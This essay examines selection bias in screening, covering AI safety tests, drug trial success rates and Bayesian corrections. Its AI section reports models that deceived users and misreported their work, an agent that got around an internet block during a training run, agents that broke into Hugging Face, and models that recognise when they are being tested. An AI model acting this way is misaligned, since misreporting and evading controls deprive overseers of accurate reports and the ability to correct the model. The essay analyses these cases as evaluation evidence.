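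Such a test is appealing because it offers a statistical guarantee. If a training process fails in a share ε of worlds, the probability that it passes in all of n randomly drawn worlds is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A process that fails in 1% of worlds would pass in 299 out of 299 less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This would address the worry that every idea on the list is bad, because the test measures how often an idea works instead of relying on a single model having passed.

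Selection could weaken the guarantee again. If researchers try 20 processes and keep one that never failed, they have had 20 chances to be misled by a lucky result, and a simple correction for this raises the number of worlds required from 299 to 597.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers only worlds like the simulated ones. Kalai acknowledges that the real world would have to be a plausible draw from the same distribution as the simulations, that simulators might be too simple or too strict, and that training a model from scratch in every world is expensive. He had no paper on the proposal when he gave the talk. The proposal may be most useful for ruling ideas out, since a process that often fails in simple worlds deserves little trust in a complicated one.

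### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders seldom hear about models that fail their developers' safety tests. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, and did so a few weeks later.

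Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a clearer example. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but decided against this in late September, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These accounts describe the kinds of failure but not how often they occurred or what standard the model had to meet.

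InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor in other ways, including writing and handling long tasks without help. The model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains as one between pushing through obstacles and staying within permitted limits. If so, a developer that trains and selects for finished tasks will tend to get models that overstep, and the safety test has to screen out a tendency that every earlier round of selection encouraged.

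InfoCity reports that OpenAI expected to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for further GPT-6 models, and Digital Trends adds that the company planned to investigate what had gone wrong. This falls between the two strategies in the earlier example. The next model may be better than a fresh draw if OpenAI finds and removes the cause, but it may have learned to pass the tests if OpenAI mainly penalises the behaviour they detected. Outsiders could better judge which had happened if they knew which tests OpenAI had kept out of training.

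OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main safety findings that OpenAI published with it. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This problem is similar to one of the reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also given users inaccurate accounts of its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a large improvement on the rejected version, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show this.

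OpenAI also found more signs of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore indicate a regression, since test results become more misleading as models get better at spotting tests. In the first example, if misaligned models learned to recognise the test and half of them passed instead of a tenth, the chance that a model that passed was aligned would fall from 50% to 17%. Greater evaluation awareness is a reason to trust the scores less, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse outside tests.

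### What incident records leave out

Even the record of harmful incidents in public use is affected by screening, because it covers only models that developers chose to release. Suppose, in the first example, that a misaligned model has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident within a year and an aligned one has a 1% chance. Among the models that passed, 10.5% would cause an incident, compared with 18.1% of all the models the developer trained if all had been released.

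Good candidates and good screening can produce the same record, as with the two research funders compared earlier. A second developer that tested none of its models would also have an incident rate of 10.5% if half of them were aligned. If competition then led the first developer to drop its test, its rate would rise to 18.1%. A government that had relied on the two records to decide which company needed supervision would have had no warning of this increase.

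Safeguards also affect the record. OpenAI monitors external users' sessions with GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, so a low number of incidents would reflect both the model and the monitoring. A developer that offered an equally well-behaved model without monitoring could have a worse record.

Some of the most serious incidents happen before release, so records of released models omit them. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A count of incidents involving the company's public products would leave this one out, although it is evidence of how the company's training methods can go wrong.

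Developers' own safety reports are also limited to models that were released. OpenAI presents its *Deployment safety* page as a record of how "deployed models" perform in evaluations. When it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling of the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Most of what became public about GPT-6.1 Astra came from Jain's remarks to a newspaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version that customers had been able to use.

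This is understandable, since a safety report exists mainly to inform the people who will use a model. But it leaves the public unable to work out where a released model belongs in the table of failed attempts. Changes in a company's procedures can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI strengthened both its alignment training and its alignment thresholds after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Either change could improve the scores of the models OpenAI releases, because better training improves the models that enter the test and a higher threshold rejects more of them.

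Publishing the rejected version's results on the same tests would be an easy first step. Readers could then see whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on the failures that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra's release. To estimate how strongly a pass indicates safety, they would also need to know how many other versions had failed and whether OpenAI had used the failed tests in later training. They can't infer the number of failed versions from one announced rejection. A company that announces no rejections may have trained only good models, or it may have corrected the bad ones until they passed.

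## Clinical success rates of drugs discovered with AI

Outsiders can count failures more easily in drug development than in AI development, because public registries list many clinical trials, including ones that companies later stop. Even so, the measured success rate of drugs discovered with AI depends heavily on which drugs and trials people count. According to the best-known figure, 80 to 90% of these drugs succeed in Phase I, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65%.

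In a Phase I trial, doctors give a drug to 20 to 100 people to learn whether it is safe, how the body handles it and what dose to use. In Phase II, they give it to as many as several hundred patients and look for signs that it works.

### Twenty-four molecules

The 80 to 90% figure comes from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) in the journal *Drug Discovery Today*. The team had ties to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), according to Dimensions' *AI discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D*. Meier, Markey and van Langen present the work on BCG's website in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* BCG advises drug companies, so it has a commercial interest in AI looking useful to them.

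According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga's team searched the pipelines of more than 100 *AI-native* companies, meaning biotechnology firms that built their research around AI from the start. They found 75 molecules that had entered clinical trials since 2015. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that, as of December 2023, 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I were successful (87.5%), as were four of the ten that had completed Phase II (40%).

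If the 24 molecules were a random sample of AI-discovered drugs, the 95% interval for the Phase I success rate would run from about 69 to 96%. This narrowly excludes the historical range of 40 to 65%, but includes the US Food and Drug Administration's figure, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, that about 70% of all drugs move on from Phase I. If 24 ordinary drugs each had a 70% chance of success, at least 21 would succeed about 4% of the time. If each had a 65% chance, this would happen about 1% of the time.

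The interval for Phase II runs from 17 to 69%, so AI-discovered drugs could be anywhere from half as likely to succeed as ordinary ones to nearly twice as likely. Whether 40% looks good also depends on what it is compared with. Jayatunga and colleagues compared it with a historical range of 30 to 40% and called it ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment data firm PitchBook counted it as an improvement on an industry average of 29%. But if ten ordinary drugs each had a 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time.

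PitchBook also predicted that a drug's chance of getting through every stage could rise from about 8% to 18% if the early results persist. If it used the 40% figure and the true Phase II rate is 29%, the 18% would fall to 13%. Half of the predicted increase would then depend on ten trials.

### Later counts

The most useful newer comparison comes from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years. He calls this a substantial advantage over programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had finished Phase III to compare.

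This is better evidence than a comparison with historical averages, because both groups come from similar companies. But Roland calls the AI group relatively small and gives neither its size nor the other group's success rate, so readers can't tell how large the advantage is or how much of it could be luck. The 75% lies within the interval for the original 24 molecules, so the two studies don't conflict.

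IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that a conference abstract identified 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 (51%) had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. The 51% is not a success rate, because the other 57 drugs include some still in Phase I. This group also contains fewer completed Phase II programmes than Jayatunga's team had found two years earlier, even though it is larger, so the two teams must have used different rules for which drugs to include or when a phase counts as complete.

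PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase II success rate of 45% for AI-native companies, against 29% across the industry, but describes the data as limited. IQVIA found no advantage when it compared AI programmes with those of similar companies. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the difference, but the two analyses may also cover different drugs.

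The original figure is still repeated without the number of drugs it was based on. In September 2026, 2 Minute Medicine's *AI designed drugs hit 90% phase I success rate in trials* attributed a 90% rate to "recent industry data" and omitted that number.

### Companies, labels and targets

Jayatunga and colleagues included only AI-native companies, which leaves out drugs that large pharmaceutical companies discovered with AI. This could raise or lower the Phase I success rate. A small company with one or two candidates has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre trial, which would raise the rate, but it may also run out of money and stop developing a good drug, which would lower it. If the search missed companies that had already closed, survivorship bias would also raise the rate. There is no direct evidence of how large any of these effects are. IQVIA's comparison suggests that company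 size doesn't explain the whole advantage.

The success rate also depends on which drugs count as AI-discovered. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label for anything from a drug whose starting molecule came from AI to one that AI helped develop throughout. If they use it more readily for drugs that do well, the success rate will be too high. No one has measured this, but zasocitinib shows how it could happen. As of November 2026, it was the closest to US approval of the drugs described as AI-discovered, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI describes the AI label as disputed. Approval would give people a reason to call it AI-discovered that they wouldn't have had if it had failed in Phase I.

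The 75 molecules also included existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. Such drugs have usually been tested in people already, so they should pass another safety trial more often than new molecules, which would raise the rate. Repurposed drugs made up only about 15% of the pipeline by 2023 but most of it before 2020, and the older programmes had more time to finish. If six of the 24 molecules were repurposed and all six passed, the rate for the others would be 15 of 18, or 83%. That is hardly lower, but its 95% interval would start at 61%, inside the historical range.

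Working on familiar *targets*, the molecules in the body that drugs act on, probably raises the success rate as well, because earlier drugs may already have shown that acting on them is reasonably safe. Jayatunga and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for their result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a similar argument by Bender and colleagues, that most AI programmes use established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. IQVIA's data support this premise, since the largest share of the AI programmes they cover used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

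But conventional drug companies also favour familiar targets. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) cites an estimate by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline. Familiar targets therefore explain the AI advantage only if AI companies favour them more than conventional companies do, and the published success rates don't show whether they do.

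The mix of diseases may lower the success rate of AI-discovered drugs. About half of the molecules in Phase I and Phase II were for cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts a cancer drug's chance of getting through all three phases below 5%, compared with PitchBook's figure of about 8% for drugs in general. The two figures come from different sources, but they suggest that adjusting for disease could make the AI-discovered drugs look better.

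### Stopped programmes and unfinished trials

A drug can complete a trial safely and still not advance to the next phase. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder designed by the British company Exscientia with a Japanese partner, entered trials in 2020 as one of the first AI-designed drugs. The partner abandoned it after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable, while IntuitionLabs reports that it failed to meet the study's criteria. An analyst might therefore count the drug as a Phase I success on safety grounds, but would count it as a failure if success meant moving on to Phase II.

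Phase II results can be just as ambiguous. In a trial of Recursion's REC-994 for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, 50% of patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, compared with 28% on placebo. Recursion still stopped the programme in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the setback to limited efficacy.

Many programmes also stop for business reasons. Jayatunga and colleagues seem to have counted these as failures, since they attribute many Phase I failures to business decisions. Counting them makes the molecules look worse than they were, but it makes the comparison fairer if the historical averages also include such stops as failures. If the averages include every drug that didn't move on, while the AI figure omits some that stopped without an announcement, the AI rate will be too high.

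It would take few missing failures to change the conclusion:

| Failures missing from the count | Phase I success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 69 to 96% |
| 2 | 81% | 62 to 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 54 to 85% |
| 9 | 64% | 47 to 78% |

If two failures were missing from the data, the interval would overlap the historical range, and if nine were missing, the success rate itself would fall inside that range. No one has shown that any failures are missing. But *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that much of the outcome data came from the companies instead of independent registries, and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures.

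Lists of failed AI drugs can't be used to correct the rate either, because they leave out the total number of attempts, as do lists of mathematical problems that AI has solved. IntuitionLabs, for example, names at least eight discontinued programmes, including a cancer drug that Schrödinger stopped developing in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase I.

Unfinished trials also bias the observed success rate, because the AI pipeline was growing by more than 60% a year. Suppose 60% of drugs pass Phase I, and that successes become public two years after a trial starts but failures take three years because companies are slow to admit them. At any cut-off date, the known successes come from all the drugs that entered trials at least two years earlier, while the known failures come only from those that entered at least three years earlier. With 60% annual growth, the first group is 1.6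 times as large as the second. The true odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5, but the observed odds are 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, or a success rate of 71%.

The bias can also go the other way. If failures become public after one year, perhaps because dangerous side effects end a trial early, the observed rate falls to 48%. Working out which effect was stronger would require start and end dates for all 75 molecules, including those with no result by December 2023.

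### Better molecules or easier tests

Jayatunga and colleagues suggest that AI may simply be good at designing drug-like molecules, which the body absorbs and tolerates well. This would explain the whole pattern. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues, Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, which AI can optimise. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and a well-designed molecule won't help if the target has little to do with the disease.

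The explanation is plausible, but familiar targets would produce much the same pattern in Phase I. The two explanations are hard to separate because many programmes combine an AI-designed molecule with a target that other companies had already studied. If AI design is the cause, AI-designed molecules should also do better against new targets, and fewer of them should fail because of side effects or poor absorption.

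Lenient decisions are another possible explanation, since passing Phase I depends partly on the company's choice to continue. Roland answers that if AI were only pushing weak programmes forward, more of them would fail in Phase II, and IQVIA didn't see this. The argument is sound, but detecting such a rise in failures takes a lot of data. Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary drugs pass Phase I and a third of those, about 17, succeed in Phase II. If lenient companies let 75 through and the extra 25 all fail, the Phase II success rate drops to 22%. Jayatunga's ten Phase II results are compatible with a rate that low, and IQVIA's may be too, depending on how many programmes it counted.

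Even a real improvement in Phase I would leave the larger problem unsolved. Shaywitz, Bender and others calculate in a 2026 paper that better success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, would do more for drug development than equal improvements elsewhere. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) quote Shaywitz and colleagues' description of AI's clinical impact so far as "disappointingly limited".

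### What a matched comparison would need

For a fair test, researchers would list every drug that entered Phase I in a given period, rather than relying on companies' current pipelines, and decide which ones count as AI-discovered before looking at the results. They could find many of the trials in public registries, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, doesn't record whether a company used AI, so they would have to check each drug's history.

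They would then match each AI drug with conventional drugs that began trials at about the same time, for the same disease, at a company of similar size. They should also match on the type of drug, whether it was new or repurposed, and how well researchers already understood its target. IQVIA matched on company type and size, but not on most of these other factors.

Both groups would need the same definition of success, such as starting Phase II within three years, and the same rule for counting drugs that were stopped for business reasons. Drugs with less than three years of follow-up would stay in the data as unfinished, and standard survival analysis can use the follow-up time each one has so far. Recording why each drug was stopped would help test whether AI-discovered molecules have fewer problems with safety and absorption.

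The number of drugs is the hardest requirement to meet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Phase I success rates of 75% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 completed programmes in each group. They would need about 290 to detect a difference between 40% and 29% in Phase II. According to the conference abstract, 60 AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase I by December 2025, and eight had completed Phase II. If both numbers grew by 60% a year, there would be enough for the Phase I comparison by about the end of 2027 and for the Phase II comparison in 2033.

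## Forecasting the success of a candidate that has passed screening

A success rate for AI-discovered drugs describes a group, but an investor or research manager usually has to decide about one candidate. It has passed a screen, and perhaps a later test gave a less flattering result. The score model from the first section can turn such a record into a forecast, in four steps:

1. Choose a base rate that starts at the candidate's present stage.
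2. Recover the candidate's earlier scores, and find out how many others the screen rejected.
3. Shrink the scores towards the average of the group that the candidate came from.
4. Run a held-out test and update the forecast.

### One survivor with two scores

In the opening example, the pool's average is zero, true quality and noise each have a variance of 1, and the top tenth pass. Suppose a candidate needs a true quality of 1.5 to succeed. Only 6.7% of the pool is that good, but 36% of the survivors are, so 36% is the right base rate for a candidate that has passed.

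Forecasters can easily use a success rate from the wrong stage. PitchBook gives a drug that is about to enter Phase I roughly an 8% chance of getting through every stage. If half of those drugs pass Phase I, one that has already passed has about a 16% chance of getting through the rest. An investor who still quotes 8% for that drug is counting the risk of failing Phase I, which it has already passed.

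Now take a survivor that scored 2.48 on the screen, which is the survivors' average. The engineers give it a fresh test with the same amount of noise, and it scores 1.0. There are several ways to combine these numbers:

| Method | Forecast of true quality | Chance of reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two scores | 1.74 | 63% |
| Shrink the fresh score towards the whole pool's average | 0.50 | 8% |
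| Use both scores and the pool's average | 1.16 | 28% |
| Use the fresh score and the survivors' own average and spread | 1.15 | 28% |

The forecast in the third row is (0 + 2.48 + 1.0) / 3. The pool's average counts as one more score because the variance in true quality across the pool equals the variance due to luck in a single test. When these variances differ, each number gets a weight of one divided by its variance.

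Averaging the scores gives too high a forecast because it ignores how rare such good candidates are. Shrinking the fresh score towards the mean of the whole pool gives too low a forecast because it treats the candidate as if it had never passed screening. A manager who has just learned about regression to the mean could easily make this second mistake.

The fall from 2.48 to 1.0 should barely change anyone's view of the candidate, even though it looks alarming. The forecast before the fresh test was already 1.24, and fresh scores for such a candidate would vary around that with a standard deviation of 1.22. A score of 1.0 is therefore ordinary, and it lowers the forecast by only 0.08.

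If the company has lost the screen score, it can use the survivors as the reference group. Their true quality averages 1.24 with a variance of 0.58, so the fresh test has a reliability of 0.37 among them. The forecast is then 1.24 + 0.37 × (1.0 − 1.24), or 1.15. Losing the screen score changes the forecast little here only because the candidate's score was typical. If it had been 4.0, the full calculation would have given 1.67, while the calculation without it would still have given 1.15.

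The company may not know the pool's average either, but it can calculate it if it knows the pass mark, the share that passed and the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a mark that lets a tenth through lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. With a pass mark of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 1.41, the average is 1.81 − 1.28 × 1.41, or about zero.

Engineers can also estimate the screen's reliability and the pool's average by retesting a batch of survivors. They plot the new scores against the screen scores and fit a line. The slope estimates the reliability, because selection narrows the range of scores without changing the slope. The pool's average is the point on the line where the two scores are equal. Both estimates are rough, because with 100 survivors a slope of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.2, and finding the average requires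 extending the line well below any score in the data.

A held-out test that misses the same failures as the screen would still leave the forecast too high, so the test should resemble real use as closely as the budget allows.

### Why the forecast needs no extra correction

None of the four steps subtracts anything for the winner's curse, and none needs to, even though the company chose the candidate for its high score. The candidates in the pool that scored exactly 2.48 have an average true quality of 1.24. A pass mark of 1.81 removes none of them, so their average stays at 1.24.

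Statisticians call this kind of forecast Bayesian, because it combines the scores with a *prior*, a description of how quality is distributed before anyone sees the scores. The statistician Philip Dawid made the general argument in 1994. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes his reason, that such forecasts are "already fully conditioned on the data". In symbols, the probability of a quality q, given a score s and the fact that the candidate passed, is proportional to

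p(q) × p(s given q) × p(pass given s)

The last factor depends on the score but not on the quality, so it is the same for every value of q and cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

The same holds when a candidate is selected as the best of several. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) compares a forecast that assumes the best-performing treatment was chosen in advance with one that accounts for its being selected because it performed best. According to Dawid's argument, the two forecasts are the same if the forecaster uses all the data.

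In Stephen Senn's 2008 example, which *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* also describes, the true effects of a class of drug compounds have a known average of zero and a variance of 1. The compound that measured best has a forecast true effect of a fifth of its measured effect, however many compounds competed. If the class average is unknown, the rejected compounds help to estimate it, so the forecast also depends on how many there were and how well they did. It still doesn't depend on the fact that this compound ranked first.

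The argument requires a correct prior, and a company can get a badly wrong one by building it from winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves a version of Dawid's result for companies that test product changes and launch the successful ones. It adds that a company would need to correct for selection if it used only the experiments that passed its launch criteria. In the running example, a prior built from the survivors' screen scores would have an average of 2.48. Shrinking a score of 2.48 towards that average would leave it unchanged, so the whole overstatement would remain.

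The argument also requires that a new candidate enters each time the screen rejects one. Mandel and Rinott worked out a case where this matters, in which an experimenter reports a series of trials only if at least two of them succeed. Suppose a laboratory follows this rule when testing an AI model on ten problems, and reports that the model solved two. Before seeing the result, a reader considers every success rate equally likely. If the laboratory trains an unrelated model for each attempt, the reader should estimate this model's success rate at 25%. If it keeps giving the same model ten new problems until a result is good enough to publish, the estimate falls to about 16%, because even a poor model would eventually solve two in one attempt. This is the simplest form of the problem of retrying a safety test until some model passes. If the laboratory also published the failed attempts, the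 reader could use them directly and would need no special correction.

### Corrections for a result reported after a search

Many developers lack a trustworthy prior or want to publish a score that doesn't depend on one. The simplest remedy is *sample splitting*, which uses some of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to measure it, and requires no assumption about the pool. In the running example, the fresh score of 1.0 is an unbiased measurement of the chosen candidate, but its error has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.58 for the forecast that uses the prior and all the data.

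Splitting the questions can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a company has sixteen candidates and enough questions for a test with a noise variance of 1. If it uses all the questions to choose, the winner's true quality averages 1.25. If it holds back half of them to score the winner, the test used for choosing has twice the noise variance, and the winner's true quality averages only 1.02. The company gets an unbiased score but loses almost a fifth of its real gain. When new questions are cheap, it should buy more instead of splitting the ones it has.

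Where data are scarce, a formula can estimate the overstatement from the candidates' scores alone. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, did this for statistical models scored by *cross-validation*, which repeatedly fits a model to most of the data and tests it on the part left out. They start by supposing that none of the K candidates is really better than a simple baseline model. The candidates' measured leads over the baseline are then luck, and the largest should be about

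σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K)

where σ is the spread of the leads, estimated from the better half of the candidates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve into standard deviations. The multiplier is 1.15 for four candidates and 1.86 for sixteen. The exact values are 1.03 and 1.77, so the formula errs slightly on the side of caution.

McLatchie and Vehtari treat the candidates as practically equivalent if the best one's lead is smaller than the expected lucky lead. They apply this idea to *forward search*, which builds a model by adding one variable at a time, each time keeping the one that helps most. At each step, they subtract 1.5 times the expected lucky lead from any gain smaller than that lead and leave larger gains unchanged.

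This makes the method better at detecting a problem than at forecasting a particular score. With sixteen candidates and a spread of 2 points, a lead of 3.8 points would be left unchanged, but a lead of 3.7 would become a loss of about 1.9. The factor of 1.5 comes from a single published example of how errors in cross-validation relate to real performance, so a developer who scores finished AI models on a separate set of questions has no reason to use it.

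The method did reasonably well in tests. In simulations where 15 of 100 variables mattered, it found roughly the point at which adding more variables stopped helping, though it corrected too little when there were only 100 observations. On four real datasets, the corrected scores were usually close enough to the results on new data to show when to stop. The method corrected too much on the dataset of sonar signals and too little for some small models on others.

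The method's main attraction is its speed. It takes seconds or minutes in searches where a single run of cross-validation can take hours. McLatchie and Vehtari also provide a warning sign for when its assumptions fail, and recommend slower methods when they do. The warning sign requires at least ten candidates. They consider the bias negligible when there are only two.

SIREN, described in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is meant for language models whose developers have searched for the best prompt. Once the search has ended, the method freezes the shortlist of prompts and tests them on questions that the search never used. It splits these questions in half at random ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts, with higher-scoring prompts getting more weight, and the other half to measure their weighted average score. It then calculates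 a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in both the choice of prompt and the measurement.

They tested SIREN with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The prompts came either from random search or from DSPy, a tool that tunes prompts automatically. The table shows how far each method's result was from a reference value, in percentage points, averaged over 44 cases per column:

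| What the developer reports | Mathematics, random search | Mathematics, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt's score on all the questions | +3.06 | +1.43 | +1.90 | +1.01 |
| One split, best prompt | +1.48 | −0.37 | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Ten splits, best prompt each time | +2.25 | +0.67 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN's near-perfect row is much less impressive than it looks. The reference value comes from applying SIREN's own weighting to 100,000 splits of the same questions, so an estimate from ten splits could hardly be far off. The weighting also barely favours the better prompt. A prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, and one that scores 30% gets 47.5%, so SIREN reports about 35%. That estimate is accurate for a developer who picks between the two prompts almost at random, but most developers would use the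 better one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods differ from the reference partly because they have a different target. The gap between the first and third rows is a fairer measure of the winner's curse, because both methods pick the best prompt outright. That gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every column, and a little of it may arise because choosing on half the questions leads to slightly worse prompts. The winner's curse was therefore present in these experiments, but much smaller than 3 points.

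The stronger argument for SIREN is that its margin of error is more reliable. In a simulation where two prompts were nearly tied, SIREN's interval contained the correct value 93.7 to 96.0% of the time, while the interval from picking the best prompt outright did so as little as 89.8% of the time. SIREN's guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, and a developer who reran the whole search might get a different shortlist and a different result.

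### When a second sample repeats the error

Splitting works if the held-out data contain the outcome itself, but it can fail completely if a predictive model has to fill in outcomes that nobody observed. The first section gave an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, in which a straight-line model recommended a worthless treatment. The paper, by Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, also shows that a more suitable model can have the same problem.

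Suppose an agency sends refugees to city A or city B, and their job prospects depend on a personal trait, such as education, but not on the city. Almost all past refugees went to B, so analysts can't tell from the data whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B. They commonly use *regularisation*, which favours small coefficients to keep a model stable. Here it makes the model attribute half of the trait's effect to refugees in general and half only to those in B.

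The model then recommends B for people with a high value of the trait and A for everyone else. If one standard deviation of the trait improves the outcome by b, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2 × b, although the real gain is zero. A second model trained on separate data will divide the effect in the same way and seem to confirm this prediction. Both models predict past cases well because so few of those cases involved city A.

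The researchers also built a realistic simulation with 43 cities in which no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22 to 75% claimed in published studies of real refugees. This doesn't show that the published gains were false. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams behind those studies produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* describes these as rigorous evidence of gains.

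One way to estimate how well a new policy for assigning refugees to cities would work is to use only the refugees who happened to go where the policy would have sent them, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to end up there. This requires known assignment probabilities and a lot of data. With 43 cities, few refugees match the policy's recommendation, so the estimate is noisy. A noisy estimate is still better than a precise but wrong one, and the more common method, which fills in the missing outcomes with a predictive model, gives no sign when it is wrong. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 used that method.

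An AI developer has much the same problem when it fits a curve to small training runs. If the curve has the wrong shape at full size, the developer won't discover this by refitting it to new small runs.

### Choosing a prior under deep uncertainty

Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the Bayesian correction gives false confidence. In a 2019 essay that also appears as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that the curse is real but objects that correcting for it requires knowing how widely true quality varies and how large the errors are. For many important decisions, he argues, nobody has the data to estimate either, so analysts make up numbers, and the result looks as well founded as the odds of a coin toss.

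Smith's example is a programme that treats children for intestinal worms. The case for it relies heavily on a study of places where infections were much worse than in some of the areas where charities now work. Analysts can discount the result to account for this difference, but Smith doubts that anyone can choose the discount reliably. He would rather gather more information and favour projects that look good under several different models.

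One reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. A manager who averages the two scores in the running example and forecasts 1.74 is behaving as if every level of quality, however extreme, had been equally likely at the start. That assumption is also a prior, and a much less plausible one than most guesses. Smith's alternative, in which a funder picks the project that looks good under the most models, is also subject to the curse, since some projects will win because several models happen to err in their favour.

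Critics also reply that the correction doesn't change the ranking of equally uncertain estimates. But Smith is worried about choices between projects whose estimates are not equally uncertain, such as one that rests on several trials and one that rests on a chain of guesses.

In the running example, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes how a narrow prior generally pulls estimates strongly towards zero, while a very wide one leaves them close to the raw scores. The second column below uses the scores of 2.48 and 1.0. The third is for a hypothetical case in which the engineers ran ten fresh tests that averaged 1.0.

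| Assumed variance of true quality in the pool | Forecast after one fresh test | Forecast after ten fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 1.65 | 1.12 |

Smith's objection is strong after one test, because a manager could get almost any forecast by choosing a convenient prior, but the choice of prior matters much less after ten tests. A company should therefore report the forecast under several priors it finds believable, and pay for more testing if those priors lead to different decisions.

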